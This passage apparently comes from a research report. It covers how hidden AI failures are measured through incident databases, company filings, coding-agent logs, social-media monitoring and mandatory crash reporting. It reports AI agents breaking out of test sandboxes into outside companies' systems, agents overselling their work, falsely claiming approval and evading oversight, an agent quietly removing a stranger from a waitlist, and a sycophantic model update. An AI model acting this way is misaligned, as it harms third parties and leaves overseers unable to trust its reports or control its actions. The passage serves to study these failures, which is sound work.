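The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes two other cases. In one, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the other, Anthropic reviewed its past evaluation runs and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

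| Case | Event | Discovery | Notice to those affected | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent, Medicare portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September |
| Claude models, three organisations | From April | July, in a review of past runs | Date not given | 30 July |
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | July | By 16 July | Hugging Face detected it itself | 16 July, with OpenAI's role on 21 July |

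In the Medicare case, detection took up to 55 days. OpenAI notified the agency at least 29 days after that, and the public found out 13 days later. The government was partly responsible for the 13-day delay. OpenAI had written to an inbox that, according to Tom's Hardware, staff checked once a day, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour on 16 September, along with six reports, none of which appeared to mention Medicare. According to Tom's Hardware, cases affecting third parties go on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. The delay is sensible because it gives the victim time to fix the weakness, but it means incidents with outside victims can surface later than harmless ones. The most recent part of the record may therefore make events look milder than they were.

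All three cases arose in testing or internal research, so they fall outside a count of deployed systems. The Medicare case is the least clear because looking up medical spending resembles an ordinary task, although OpenAI called the work an "internal evaluation". A researcher who counts a company's own use of its models as deployment would include it. The 17 unsanctioned actions that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August also fall outside the count because they took place during the institute's own cyber tests.

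The cause is also uncertain. The Institute for Security and Technology sees goal misgeneralization in the Hugging Face case because the agents were fixated on solving a narrow test challenge. But it also asks what the evaluation prompts said, which would help separate the models' behaviour from constraints that people had specified badly. In the Anthropic case, the prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration made this untrue. One could reasonably blame the instructions, the test environment or the model.

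Anthropic's disclosure includes a denominator, which incident databases lack. The company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six affected, or about 4 in 100,000. This rate covers one company's evaluations, some of them in a faulty environment, and should not be applied to customers' use of Claude.

Publication dates make it look as if these failures suddenly increased in July and August, probably in part because companies were searching their logs at the same time. The Anthropic incidents began in April, but the company reported them nine days after OpenAI and Hugging Face published their joint account.

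### How lags distort a trend

Suppose 100 incidents happen every year. Fifty become known by the end of the year in which they happen, 30 more during the following year, and the last 20 in the year after that. At the end of 2026 the record looks like this:

| Year of incident | Actual incidents | Known by the end of 2026 | Correction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 | 100 | none |
| 2025 | 100 | 80 | × 1.25 |
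| 2026 | 100 | 50 | × 2 |

Suppose 100 incidents occurred in 2024 and another 100 in 2026, and all of the 2024 incidents are now known but only half of the 2026 ones. Incidents would seem to have halved in two years. Doubling the 2026 count corrects this only if the delay before incidents become known is stable. If journalists found incidents faster and 70 of the 2026 incidents were already known, doubling would give 140, a false increase of 40 percent. If companies became more secretive and only 30 were known, doubling would give 60, a false decline of 40 percent.

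In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared the date when a harm began with the date under which a database lists it, for incidents that had both. The median gap was 117 days. A quarter of the gaps were five days or less, and another quarter were 485 days or more. Some of the long gaps may come from harms that continued for months before anyone reported them.

Reporting delays also differ by type of failure. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* gives a mean delay of 170 days for incidents with autonomous vehicles and a median of one day for deepfakes after 2021. These figures are not directly comparable, because a few very late reports can raise a mean a lot. The curve fitted to the vehicle delays implies a median of only about 17 days, with around 12 percent of delays longer than a year. Deepfakes still surface faster, presumably because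 people see them as soon as someone posts them, but a wrong training target may never become visible in this way.

If mismatches surface more slowly than other failures, their recorded share will be too low in recent years, even if they are all reported eventually. Suppose 20 of each year's 100 incidents are mismatches. By the end of the year, 5 of them are known, along with 45 of the other 80. Mismatches then make up 10 percent of known incidents, and their share rises to the true 20 percent over the next two years. Someone who compared the latest year with older ones would wrongly conclude that mismatches were becoming less common.

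Epidemiologists call the correction for late reports *nowcasting*. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* applies it to the latest six months of vehicle incidents and the latest four months of deepfake incidents. The method assumes that present delays resemble past ones, which is doubtful for an archive that depends on a small group of people, because the delays could change if a few of them stopped contributing. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors made 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions to the AI Incident Database, and that most of these contributors submit an article when they happen to read one.

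Nowcasting cannot recover failures that are never reported. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* shows this by comparing monthly vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database with the collisions that companies must report in California. The correlation was only 0.12. Shifting one series by two months to allow for slow reporting raised it to 0.20, which was not statistically significant. Delay therefore explains little of the difference.

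### What companies put in their filings

Researchers can use company filings to test how much firms disclose without prompting from the press. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether these filings covered the kinds of harm that the companies' AI systems later caused.

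Researchers merged three public databases into a set of 9,001 incidents and collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies. A language model assigned the incidents and passages from the filings to the same 24 risk types, taken from MIT's AI Risk Repository. A second model and a human coder checked samples. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had submitted filings both before and after the event.

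| When the filings named the incident's risk type | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |
| Before and after | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |

Half of the incidents had no matching disclosure. In the other half, a disclosure counted as a match if the company had merely named the type of risk. For example, Microsoft's general sentence "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as a match for false statements by its Bing chatbot. Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 cases, or 1.7 percent.

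The share of incidents with no match in the filings depends on how finely the researchers matched them. It was 50 percent with 24 risk types, 42 percent with seven broad risk domains, and 26 percent when any mention of an AI harm counted as a match.

The sample also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, even though OpenAI has more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. Five companies account for 76 percent of the matched incidents. A company's failure to disclose a type of risk doesn't show that it broke the law, because an incident that is serious for its victims may be too small to matter to investors in a very large firm.

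The study covers only incidents that had already become public, which is its main limitation for estimating hidden failures. Companies reported 1.7 percent of these incidents in their filings, but that figure does not measure how many other incidents they kept from the public. The study also does not isolate objective mismatches. Filings covered the risk types of 67 percent of "system failures", but this group consists of security weaknesses, false information and lack of robustness, and does not include MIT's type for systems that pursue their own goals.

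Incidents also seem to have little influence on what companies disclose. Allmendinger and colleagues found 972 cases in which a company began to disclose a type of risk, and only 6 percent of these came within a year after an incident of that type at the same company. But 94 percent of the 972 came in 2023 or later, after ChatGPT had made AI risks a common topic.

### How organisations respond once an incident is public

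In 2023 the AI Incident Database began to tag official responses from developers and deployers, in the hope that these responses would explain what had gone wrong, as company responses to security breaches often do. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined the results for 962 incidents. Only 48 had a tagged response, and most of the tagged reports were something else, such as a victim's reaction or a quote a journalist had obtained from a spokesperson.

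Only five of the tagged reports were official statements that companies had volunteered. The paper gives the total number of tagged reports as 163 in one place and 64 in another, so this is either 3 or 8 percent. The statements concerned cases the companies could hardly deny, such as Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which posted racist messages, and a security robot that ran into a toddler. The companies said they intended to learn from the events but did not explain what they had learned.

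The less direct replies often shifted the blame. After a tool for predicting sepsis made far more errors at a hospital than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson said that customers could adjust the tool themselves. Such a reply could lead an annotator to blame the hospital's settings when the model was at fault.

The count of five is probably too low, because a statement enters the database only if someone submits it and an editor tags it. However, missing submissions can't explain why the statements that are in the database lack detail.

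### Reasons to stay silent and reasons to disclose

A company that publishes the cause of a failure gives potential claimants evidence. US securities law can also make silence safer. Allmendinger and colleagues explain that private investors cannot sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a pure omission, though the SEC can still enforce its disclosure requirements. But a company that describes a risk as hypothetical after it has already happened may be misleading investors, and the SEC has settled charges of this kind with Facebook and others.

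Disclosing failures also hurts a company's reputation, because a company that searches its logs and publishes what it finds looks worse than a competitor that never searched. After the Hugging Face breach, a congressional subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told it to preserve its records. Disclosure may also help competitors, since a full account of a faulty reward signal reveals something about how the company trains its models and lets rivals avoid the same mistake.

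Companies also have reasons to disclose failures early. Someone else may publish first, as Hugging Face did when it disclosed the July breach five days before its joint account with OpenAI. A delay can also become a scandal, as it did in Australia, where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged to the prime minister that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch here". Early disclosure lets a company give its own explanation and helps those affected protect themselves. New laws will also require companies to report some incidents.

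There is some evidence that openness reduces harm. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. This is a good argument for requiring disclosure, but a weaker reason for a company to volunteer it, because much of the benefit goes to the workers or users who would otherwise be hurt.

The pressure to disclose a failure is strongest when outsiders already know about it or soon will, and weakest when a system scores well on a badly chosen proxy and there is no identifiable victim.

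### A cause the developer published

Some failures are found and disclosed quickly. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a language model used in ChatGPT. Users soon found it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered them and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April and published a detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

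According to this account, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that this signal and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The training objective was misspecified because it gave too much weight to immediate approval as a substitute for helpfulness.

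Here too, most of the results from OpenAI's pre-release tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the model anyway. The company later said that this was the wrong decision.

This failure belongs in a count of deployed systems, unlike the 2026 test breaches. Because the developer explained the cause within a week, an annotator could be more confident than usual in labeling it an objective mismatch, though some doubt remains because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and had changed several things at once. OpenAI's account also omits how many conversations the update affected, so it can't be used to calculate a rate.

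The circumstances favoured quick disclosure. Anyone with a ChatGPT account could see the sycophantic behaviour and post examples, and OpenAI could restore the old version within days. Sycophancy in a model with a few hundred business customers might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### What unequal reporting does to the share

Uneven reporting can greatly distort the recorded share of mismatches. If mismatches are 30 percent of failures but only a tenth as likely as other failures to be reported, 1,000 failures might leave 3 entries for mismatches and 70 for everything else. Mismatches would then make up about 4 percent of the record.

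More generally, if *s* is the true share of mismatches and *r* is their reporting probability divided by that of other failures:

**recorded share = s × r / (s × r + 1 − s)**

The share of mismatches in the record does not depend on the overall level of reporting. If ten times as many failures of every kind were reported, the record would have 730 entries instead of 73, and mismatches would still make up about 4 percent of them.

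A researcher faces the problem in reverse, because she knows the recorded share and wants the true one. If the recorded share is 4 percent, the answer depends almost entirely on *r*:

| How likely a mismatch is to be reported, relative to other failures | True share |
|---|---|
| Twice as likely | 2% |
| Equally likely | 4% |
| Half as likely | 8% |
| A tenth as likely | 29% |
| A hundredth as likely | 81% |

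The same correction applies to the MIT classification of the AI Incident Database, in which at most 0.8 percent of incidents involve an AI system pursuing its own goals. If such incidents were a tenth as likely to be reported as others, the upper limit would rise to about 7.5 percent, even if every label were correct.

Nobody has measured *r*, and it probably varies widely among mismatches. An agent that breaks into a government website makes headlines around the world, so such mismatches may be more likely than ordinary errors to enter the record. A scoring formula can rank patients by the wrong quantity without obvious signs of failure, which makes that mismatch much less likely to be recorded. To estimate *r*, researchers would need a sample of failures selected regardless of whether anyone had reported them.

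## What logs and user posts show about mismatches in real use

Logs of real use contain whole conversations, including uneventful ones, so researchers can count both failures and uses. They come close to providing a sample of failures that doesn't depend on anyone reporting them. Social media posts contain only what someone chose to share. Researchers published large studies of both in 2026, and most of the evidence concerns AI agents that write software.

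### A study of 20,574 coding sessions

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 conversations between developers and coding agents from 1,639 public software projects in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They collected 14,789 of them from GitHub. Developers had saved these between September 2024 and April 2026 with SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories. The other 5,785 came from SWE-chat, a dataset of sessions from developers who agreed to public logging. About 60 percent of the sessions took place in code editors such as Cursor and the rest on the command line, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Code.

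Tang and colleagues define misalignment as a breakdown that becomes visible when the developer objects or corrects the agent. They compare the agent's behaviour with what the developer asked for and what the developer meant. This definition is broader than objective mismatch because it also covers ordinary coding errors.

GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model, read each session as a whole, since an objection in the eighth message may only make sense in light of an instruction in the third. It found 29,896 candidate episodes and had to support each one with quotations. In a second pass, the model checked each claim against its evidence and kept 16,118 (54 percent). In 58 percent of the rejected cases, the claim depended on something the log couldn't show, such as whether the agent had done some work outside the chat. Most of the other rejected claims were about behaviour that the developer had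 never objected to.

Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93 percent to be genuine. Annotators also rated how completely the model had found the valid episodes in 30 sessions, giving an average score of 1.77 out of 2. A looser second pass kept more episodes, but 27 of the 30 additional ones the researchers checked were false. The count therefore seems fairly reliable for breakdowns that developers objected to.

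There were 13.2 episodes per 100 user messages in code editors and 5.1 on the command line. The breakdown of episodes by setting implies about 0.85 episodes per editor session and 0.68 per command-line session. The editor rate is therefore 2.6 times the command-line rate per message but only about 25 percent higher per session, because command-line sessions are longer.

Episodes also cluster. After a session with an episode, the next session in the same project had a 52 percent chance of containing one, compared with 34 percent after a session without one. If these rates are stable, roughly four in ten sessions contained an episode.

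### Symptoms and causes

The researchers developed their categories from the episodes, then used GPT-5.4 to apply them to the full set. An episode can have more than one label, so each set of percentages adds up to more than 100.

| Symptom | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Violated a constraint the developer had stated | 38.3% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% |
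| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | 11.6% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% |
| Ran a faulty command | 2.9% |

| Cause | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Failure to follow a clear instruction | 36.5% |
| Impossible to determine from the log | 26.9% |
| Underspecified instruction | 15.4% |
| Action before gathering enough information | 11.1% |
| Expansion of the task's scope | 9.5% |
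| Loss of earlier context | 4.3% |
| A default that overrode an explicit constraint | 2.4% |

The most common cause, "failure to follow a clear instruction," largely restates the symptom. The model assigned it to 74 percent of constraint violations, and Tang and colleagues treat it as the category for cases where no more specific cause fits. About 60 percent of episodes either fall into this category or have a cause that could not be determined, so they have no real explanation.

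### Which episodes are objective mismatches

Faulty code and malformed commands are usually capability failures, because the agent was attempting the right task. The other categories are harder to classify.

Underspecified instructions fit the definition of misspecification. In one session, a developer asked whether a web page could have pagination. The agent built a page that scrolls endlessly, and the developer then asked how to get to the next page. The agent followed something other than what the developer wanted because the instruction hadn't fully captured it, even if a more capable agent would have understood the request or asked what it meant.

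Agents also expand tasks by pursuing goals that nobody set. Another developer asked why a slide was in landscape format. The agent took the question as a complaint and changed the format, although the developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape.

Cases where an agent's defaults override a developer's instructions can resemble goal misgeneralization. An agent that adds elaborate checks to a script when a developer has asked for minimal code may be following a habit that worked well in training. But this category also includes agents that simply lack knowledge, such as those that refuse to use a new model because they don't know it exists.

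Failures to follow clear instructions are the hardest to classify. Suppose a developer tells an agent to mark tasks as done only after approval, and the agent marks them without it. The agent may be pursuing completion at the expense of the rule, or it may have lost track of the rule. Tang and colleagues suggest, but don't test, that training may reward working code and finished tasks more than obeying constraints and reporting honestly, which are harder to measure. If so, in many of these failures, the companies that trained the agents would have misspecified the objective.

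Multiplying the rate of episodes by the share with a given cause gives a rough rate of objective mismatches. The result depends on which causes count:

| Causes counted as mismatches | Share of episodes | Per 1,000 messages in editors | Per 1,000 messages on the command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified instructions and overriding defaults | 18% | 27 | 7 |
| The above and expanded scope | 27% | 41 | 10 |
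| The above and failures to follow clear instructions | 64% | 80 | 35 |
| The above and undeterminable causes | 91% | 119 | 47 |

These figures are slightly too high, because 6 percent of episodes have two causes and may count twice. Even so, the choice of definition changes the share about fivefold. Counted by symptom instead, about 33 percent of episodes involve an agent that misread the developer's intent, went beyond the request, or did both.

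The cause labels are also among the least reliable in the study. Two researchers who independently labelled 100 episodes chose the same causes 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for symptoms. The model matched their agreed cause labels 72 percent of the time. If 5 percent of the episodes outside the first row really belonged in it, the narrowest estimate would rise from 18 to 22 percent.

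### Severity and trends

In 90.5 percent of episodes, the only harm was that the developer wasted effort or lost trust. Another 8.4 percent caused damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes, or about one per 1,900 sessions, caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of these, an agent repeatedly changed the configuration of a cloud service, and the developer said the changes had destroyed user data.

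The model's severity ratings matched the experts' only 64 percent of the time, so the exact percentages are uncertain. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, divided episodes differently between wasted effort and minor damage, but it also rated very few as hard to reverse. Most of these failures would never enter the AI Incident Database, whose editors look for harm beyond ordinary inconvenience.

Tang and colleagues caution that low severity doesn't mean the agents are safe, because developers may be catching errors before they spread. Among the 9 percent of episodes with a visible resolution, 91 percent needed a correction from the developer. That figure is high partly because of how an episode is defined. A mistake that the agent fixes before the developer objects is unlikely to count as one.

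Between February 2025 and April 2026, the rate of episodes fell by about 0.8 per 100 messages each month. Part of this decline could come from the growth of command-line sessions, which have fewer episodes per message. If all messages had come from editors at the start and half from the command line by the end, the average would have fallen from 13 to about 9 per 100 messages without any improvement in either setting.

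Over the same period, constraint violations and misreported work made up a growing share of episodes, while the shares for faulty code, wrong diagnoses and overreach fell. The increase in share was statistically significant in both settings for constraint violations, but for misreported work only when the researchers combined the settings. Episodes became less frequent overall, so these rising shares don't show that agents broke constraints or misreported work more often per message.

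### Failures missing from the coding logs

The logs come from people who chose to publish their sessions, so early adopters are overrepresented and work inside companies is mostly missing. Developers also fix many errors without comment by editing or discarding the code. Tang and colleagues expect this to hide minor coding errors more than broken constraints or overreach, which developers tend to complain about.

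Silent corrections could therefore make the share of objective mismatches too high in the logs, whereas the share in news databases is probably too low. But the logs also miss mismatches that the developer never notices, so it is unclear whether they overstate or understate the share overall.

### Pushback is not the same as failure

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) reports a much higher figure from overlapping data. In Claude Code sessions, developers pushed back or interrupted the agent in 50.2 percent of turns (45.7 percent pushback and 4.5 percent interruptions). This is from the September 2026 version of the dataset, which has almost 18,000 sessions and 229,000 user prompts. For the first release, which had 6,000 sessions, Tang and colleagues cite 41 percent pushback and 5 percent interruptions. The newer version covers many more developers, so the increase doesn't necessarily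 mean that agents got worse.

Pushback in SWE-chat is about nine times as frequent as the command-line episodes that Tang and colleagues counted. Most of the gap probably comes from different definitions. Baumann and colleagues used a language model to label individual messages as corrections, rejections or reports of failure. If a developer asked for a different colour after seeing a first draft, that could count as pushback even though the agent did nothing wrong. Tang and colleagues kept only breakdowns with clear evidence, and could combine several messages into one episode.

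The most common type of user in SWE-chat is the "expert nitpicker", who has a stable goal and corrects details along the way. A language model gave 87.5 percent of sessions a success score of at least 50 out of 100. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3 percent of turns, so some user pushback may concern details that the agent could have asked about first.

Baumann and colleagues read the 50 lowest-scoring sessions and often found that the agent had produced work unrelated to the request. These are plausible objective mismatches, but severe confusion could also produce them. Success scores could be too high if developers abandon bad sessions before the tool captures them. If 10 percent of all sessions were missing for this reason and would have scored zero, including them would lower the average from 73 to 66.

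Researchers can also look for specific behaviours without waiting for a developer to object. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research organisation Transluce, examines 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and from Transluce's own use of coding agents. Its automated judges found that agents severely oversold their success in about 2 percent of sessions and severely evaded oversight in a similar share. For example, agents falsely claimed that another agent had approved their work.

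Tang and colleagues' figures imply about 18 episodes of misreported work per 100 sessions, roughly ten times Transluce's figure for overselling. Tang and colleagues include any premature claim of success that draws a complaint. Transluce doesn't require a complaint, but it counts only severe cases. A false claim of success is much stronger evidence of an objective mismatch if the agent knew its code failed than if it mistakenly believed the code worked.

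### Incidents that users share on X

The Loss of Control Observatory looks for cases that people post on X, formerly Twitter. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs it with funding from the UK AI Security Institute. The study behind it, *Scheming in the wild*, covers 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 and filters posts in stages:

1. A keyword search collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, described misbehaviour or expressed alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat.
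2. A cheap language model, told to keep borderline cases, reduced these to 183,420.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 scored each post from 0 to 9 for evidence of "scheming", meaning the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, or of related behaviour. It gave 895 posts a score of at least 5.
4. The researchers merged duplicate reports and removed experiments, which left 698 incidents.

A score of 5 means the post contains clear evidence and a scheming-related explanation is more plausible than an innocent one. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a threshold of 6 would have left only 182. On 52 test posts, the model agreed with the consensus of two human reviewers slightly better than the reviewers agreed with each other (weighted kappas of 0.77 and 0.70). The researchers chose these posts to include examples of each behaviour, so agreement on ordinary posts could differ.

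The scoring instructions come closer to isolating objective mismatches than most incident taxonomies do, because they require the model to assume a mundane error when in doubt. One agent, asked to set up a demonstration account with realistic data, gave the account a paid subscription by writing it directly into the live database. It may have put realism ahead of a limit the user took for granted.

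In other incidents, it is less clear that the AI pursued the wrong objective. A Google coding agent misinterpreted an instruction to clear a cache and deleted an entire drive, including years of photographs. Another agent, managing a cryptocurrency fund, sent tokens worth about $270,000 to a stranger who had manipulated it. That incident is closer to a security breach. The researchers acknowledge that limited capability could explain many of the more severe harms.

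### What the fivefold increase can show

Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the study period. To check whether people were simply talking more about AI misbehaviour, the researchers compared this with two broader counts:

| Monthly count | First month | Last month | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming-related incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | about 53,450 | 1.7-fold |
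| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |

Growth in general complaints about AI therefore can't explain most of the increase. But neither comparison measures how much people used AI agents. Several new agentic models came out during these months, along with OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running personal agents. If use of agents also grew fivefold, the rate of incidents per use could have stayed the same. Users may also have become more likely to post screenshots that met the evidence threshold. The researchers list wider adoption, more capable models, changes in reporting and changes in the models' tendencies as possible explanations, but they can't separate their effects.

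Later counts suggest that the rise was not steady. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) gives more than 300 incidents for July, almost double the number in June. June's count was therefore probably not much more than 150. If the method hadn't changed, the monthly count had fallen by about half since the last month of the study, when it was 319. News of the Hugging Face breach in July may have made people more likely to notice and share such cases. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) gives a total of more than 1,600 incidents for 2026 by late August.

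### Why 698 out of 183,420 is not a failure rate

The 698 incidents amount to 0.4 percent of the 183,420 posts. The search terms and the first language model had selected these posts because they might describe misbehaviour, so conversations in which nothing went wrong are mostly missing, as are failures that nobody posted. The percentage therefore doesn't measure how often AI conversations go wrong, though readers could take it that way because the study's abstract calls the posts transcripts.

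Suppose an agent runs a million sessions and misbehaves in 1,000 of them. Ten users post about it, and the search also finds 990 jokes, vague complaints and false alarms. Real failures then make up 1 percent of the posts, although the agent's true failure rate is 0.1 percent. If the number of irrelevant posts halves the next month, that share rises to about 2 percent without any change in the agent. The researchers note that their method can't supply the total number of interactions.

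The number of incidents is still useful as a partial count of failures, and it is much larger than the count in news-based sources. Atherton lists 109 new entries of all kinds in the AI Incident Database for February to April 2026, while the Observatory found 319 scheming-related incidents in about a month. The OECD monitor recorded news of the July surge as a single entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

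A case can appear on X without interesting a journalist, but someone still has to notice it, recognise that it matters and post about it. According to Eastern Eye, software developers posted most of the cases in 2026. Failures in hospitals or government offices are much less likely to appear, because staff there may be unable to share screenshots.

### What developers publish about real use

AI companies can analyse logs from all their users, but several of their published figures lack either a count of failures or a count of ordinary uses.

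*Agentic Coding in the Wild*, by Liu, Qiu and colleagues, analyses a sample of GitHub Copilot use from June 2026, with 3.2 million users and 13 million sessions. These totals could serve as the denominator for a mismatch rate. However, the study, published by GitHub's owner, Microsoft, was meant to describe the computing workload, so it does not count objective mismatches.

Even a very low failure rate would produce many failures at that scale. If severe overselling were a hundredth as common in the Copilot sessions as in Transluce's sample, there would be about 2,600 cases, more than eight times the roughly 300 incidents of all kinds that the Observatory found on X in July. The comparison is only illustrative, because nobody has measured overselling in the Copilot sessions.

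OpenAI's 0.15 percent figure is the share of ChatGPT users in distress, not the share of responses that were bad. OpenAI also reports a 65 percent reduction in undesired responses but hasn't published the starting level. Anthropic's six affected runs out of 141,006 were evaluations. All these figures come from the companies' own analysis of records that outsiders can't freely inspect.

The public coding logs are easier to check. Tang and colleagues released their labels and session data, which lets other researchers reproduce their totals. They also published some of the underlying quotations, so readers can judge individual episodes. A developer could allow a similar check by giving independent reviewers a random sample of sessions, including those with no complaint, and publishing how many failures the reviewers found.

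### What logs still miss

Logs often contain the user's original instruction, which news reports usually omit. Researchers can therefore compare what the user asked for with what the agent did. But logs don't show what the company rewarded during training, so researchers usually can't use them to distinguish misspecification from goal misgeneralization.

Studies that rely on objections from users can also miss harm to other people. Eastern Eye describes a case in which an OpenClaw agent, without its user's knowledge, removed a gym member from the waiting list for a popular class so that its user could get a place. The agent later apologised. A user who got the place without learning how might have had no reason to object, and the person removed from the list would not have seen the conversation.

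The mismatch in the health-cost software would have been even harder to detect this way, because a log of its scores alone would not have shown how sick the patients were.

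## What mandatory reporting revealed about cars, medical devices and aviation

Logs and social media posts reach researchers because someone chose to share them. A legal duty to report removes much of that choice, so it should make incidents more likely to be reported. Regulators of cars, medical devices and aircraft have imposed such duties for years, and the resulting records show which of the missing quantities can be learned from mandatory reporting.

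### The US order on automated-driving crashes

In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, ordered specified manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving under at least some conditions, as in a robotaxi. It also covers "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver stays attentive.

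NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current thresholds. A crash on a public road qualifies if the system was engaged at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, and if it had one of these results:

| Result of the crash | Automated driving | Level 2 | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, airbag deployment, or a struck pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Yes | Yes | Five days |
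| A vehicle towed away | Yes | No | Five days |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | Yes | No | 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, if the automated vehicle was the only one involved or struck something | Yes | No | 15th of the next month |

The deadline runs from when a company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story it has not verified. Companies that fail to report risk penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

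The 2025 amendment took effect on 16 June. Earlier versions required a report whenever an automated vehicle made any physical contact. The amendment added the damage threshold and ended most duplicate reports from companies involved in the same crash. A drop in reports after June 2025 could therefore be due to the new rules alone.

On its data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, NHTSA warns that it has not adjusted the counts for miles driven or fleet size, neither of which companies have to submit. NHTSA adds that a manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data automatically may report more crashes than one that relies on customers to call. This difference matters most for Level 2 systems, because private owners drive most of these cars and the manufacturer may never learn of a crash. In an early summary of the data, NHTSA wrote that the overall number of reports "is not a meaningful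 safety metric".

The published fields describe the vehicle, the road, the crash and any police investigation, but NHTSA lists no field for a technical cause, so an analyst would have to infer it from the narrative. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep confidential the narrative, the software version and whether the vehicle was operating within the conditions it was designed for. These three fields are the most likely to help explain a failure.

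Companies can also leave the most important behaviour out of a compulsory report. In October 2023 a car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and dragged her as it tried to pull over. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports under the order, and in 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty.

### What published mileage made possible

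Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, voluntarily publishes the miles its cars drive without a human driver. Its researchers have used these figures in peer-reviewed comparisons with human drivers. An early comparison by Kusano and colleagues (2024) covered 7.1 million miles and found 80 percent fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes per mile, as summarised in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). Kusano and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) extended the work to 56.7 million miles and split crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Waymo was claiming 94 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, based on more than 220 million miles.

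An independent study shows how much work lies between the compulsory reports and a rate. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), started with every report on highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. They read the narratives and narrowed the set step by step:

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Reports submitted | 1,692 |
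| Separate incidents | 977 |
| Crashes on public roads with the automation driving and a usable narrative | 736 |
| Crashes that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police | 159 |
| Of these, crashes with no human driver in the vehicle | 105 |
| Of these, Waymo crashes | 64 |

The fourth step corrects for differences in what companies and ordinary drivers report. US drivers generally have to report crashes above a damage threshold, but many don't. Teoh and colleagues cite an estimate by Blincoe and colleagues (2023) that over half of US crashes in 2019 went unreported to the police. Some of these may have fallen below the threshold, but that is less likely to explain why about a third of crashes with injuries also went unreported. A legal duty to report leaves large gaps when it falls on millions of individuals who have a reason to stay quiet.

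Failing to limit the data to comparable crashes would reverse the result. Before that step, the data contain 372 crashes of driverless Waymo cars over about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so Waymo cars would appear to crash almost twice as often. With only the 64 comparable crashes, Waymo's rate is 1.28 per million miles, 68 percent below the human rate. For crashes with injuries, Waymo's rate is 0.28 per million miles, 81 percent below the human rate of 1.49.

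Waymo's comparable crashes rose from 16 in 2023 to 47 in 2024, but its crash rate fell from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles because its driverless miles rose from roughly 9 million to 40 million. Cruise had 41 comparable driverless crashes over the whole period, fewer than Waymo, but Teoh and colleagues could not calculate its crash rate because they had no comparable mileage figures.

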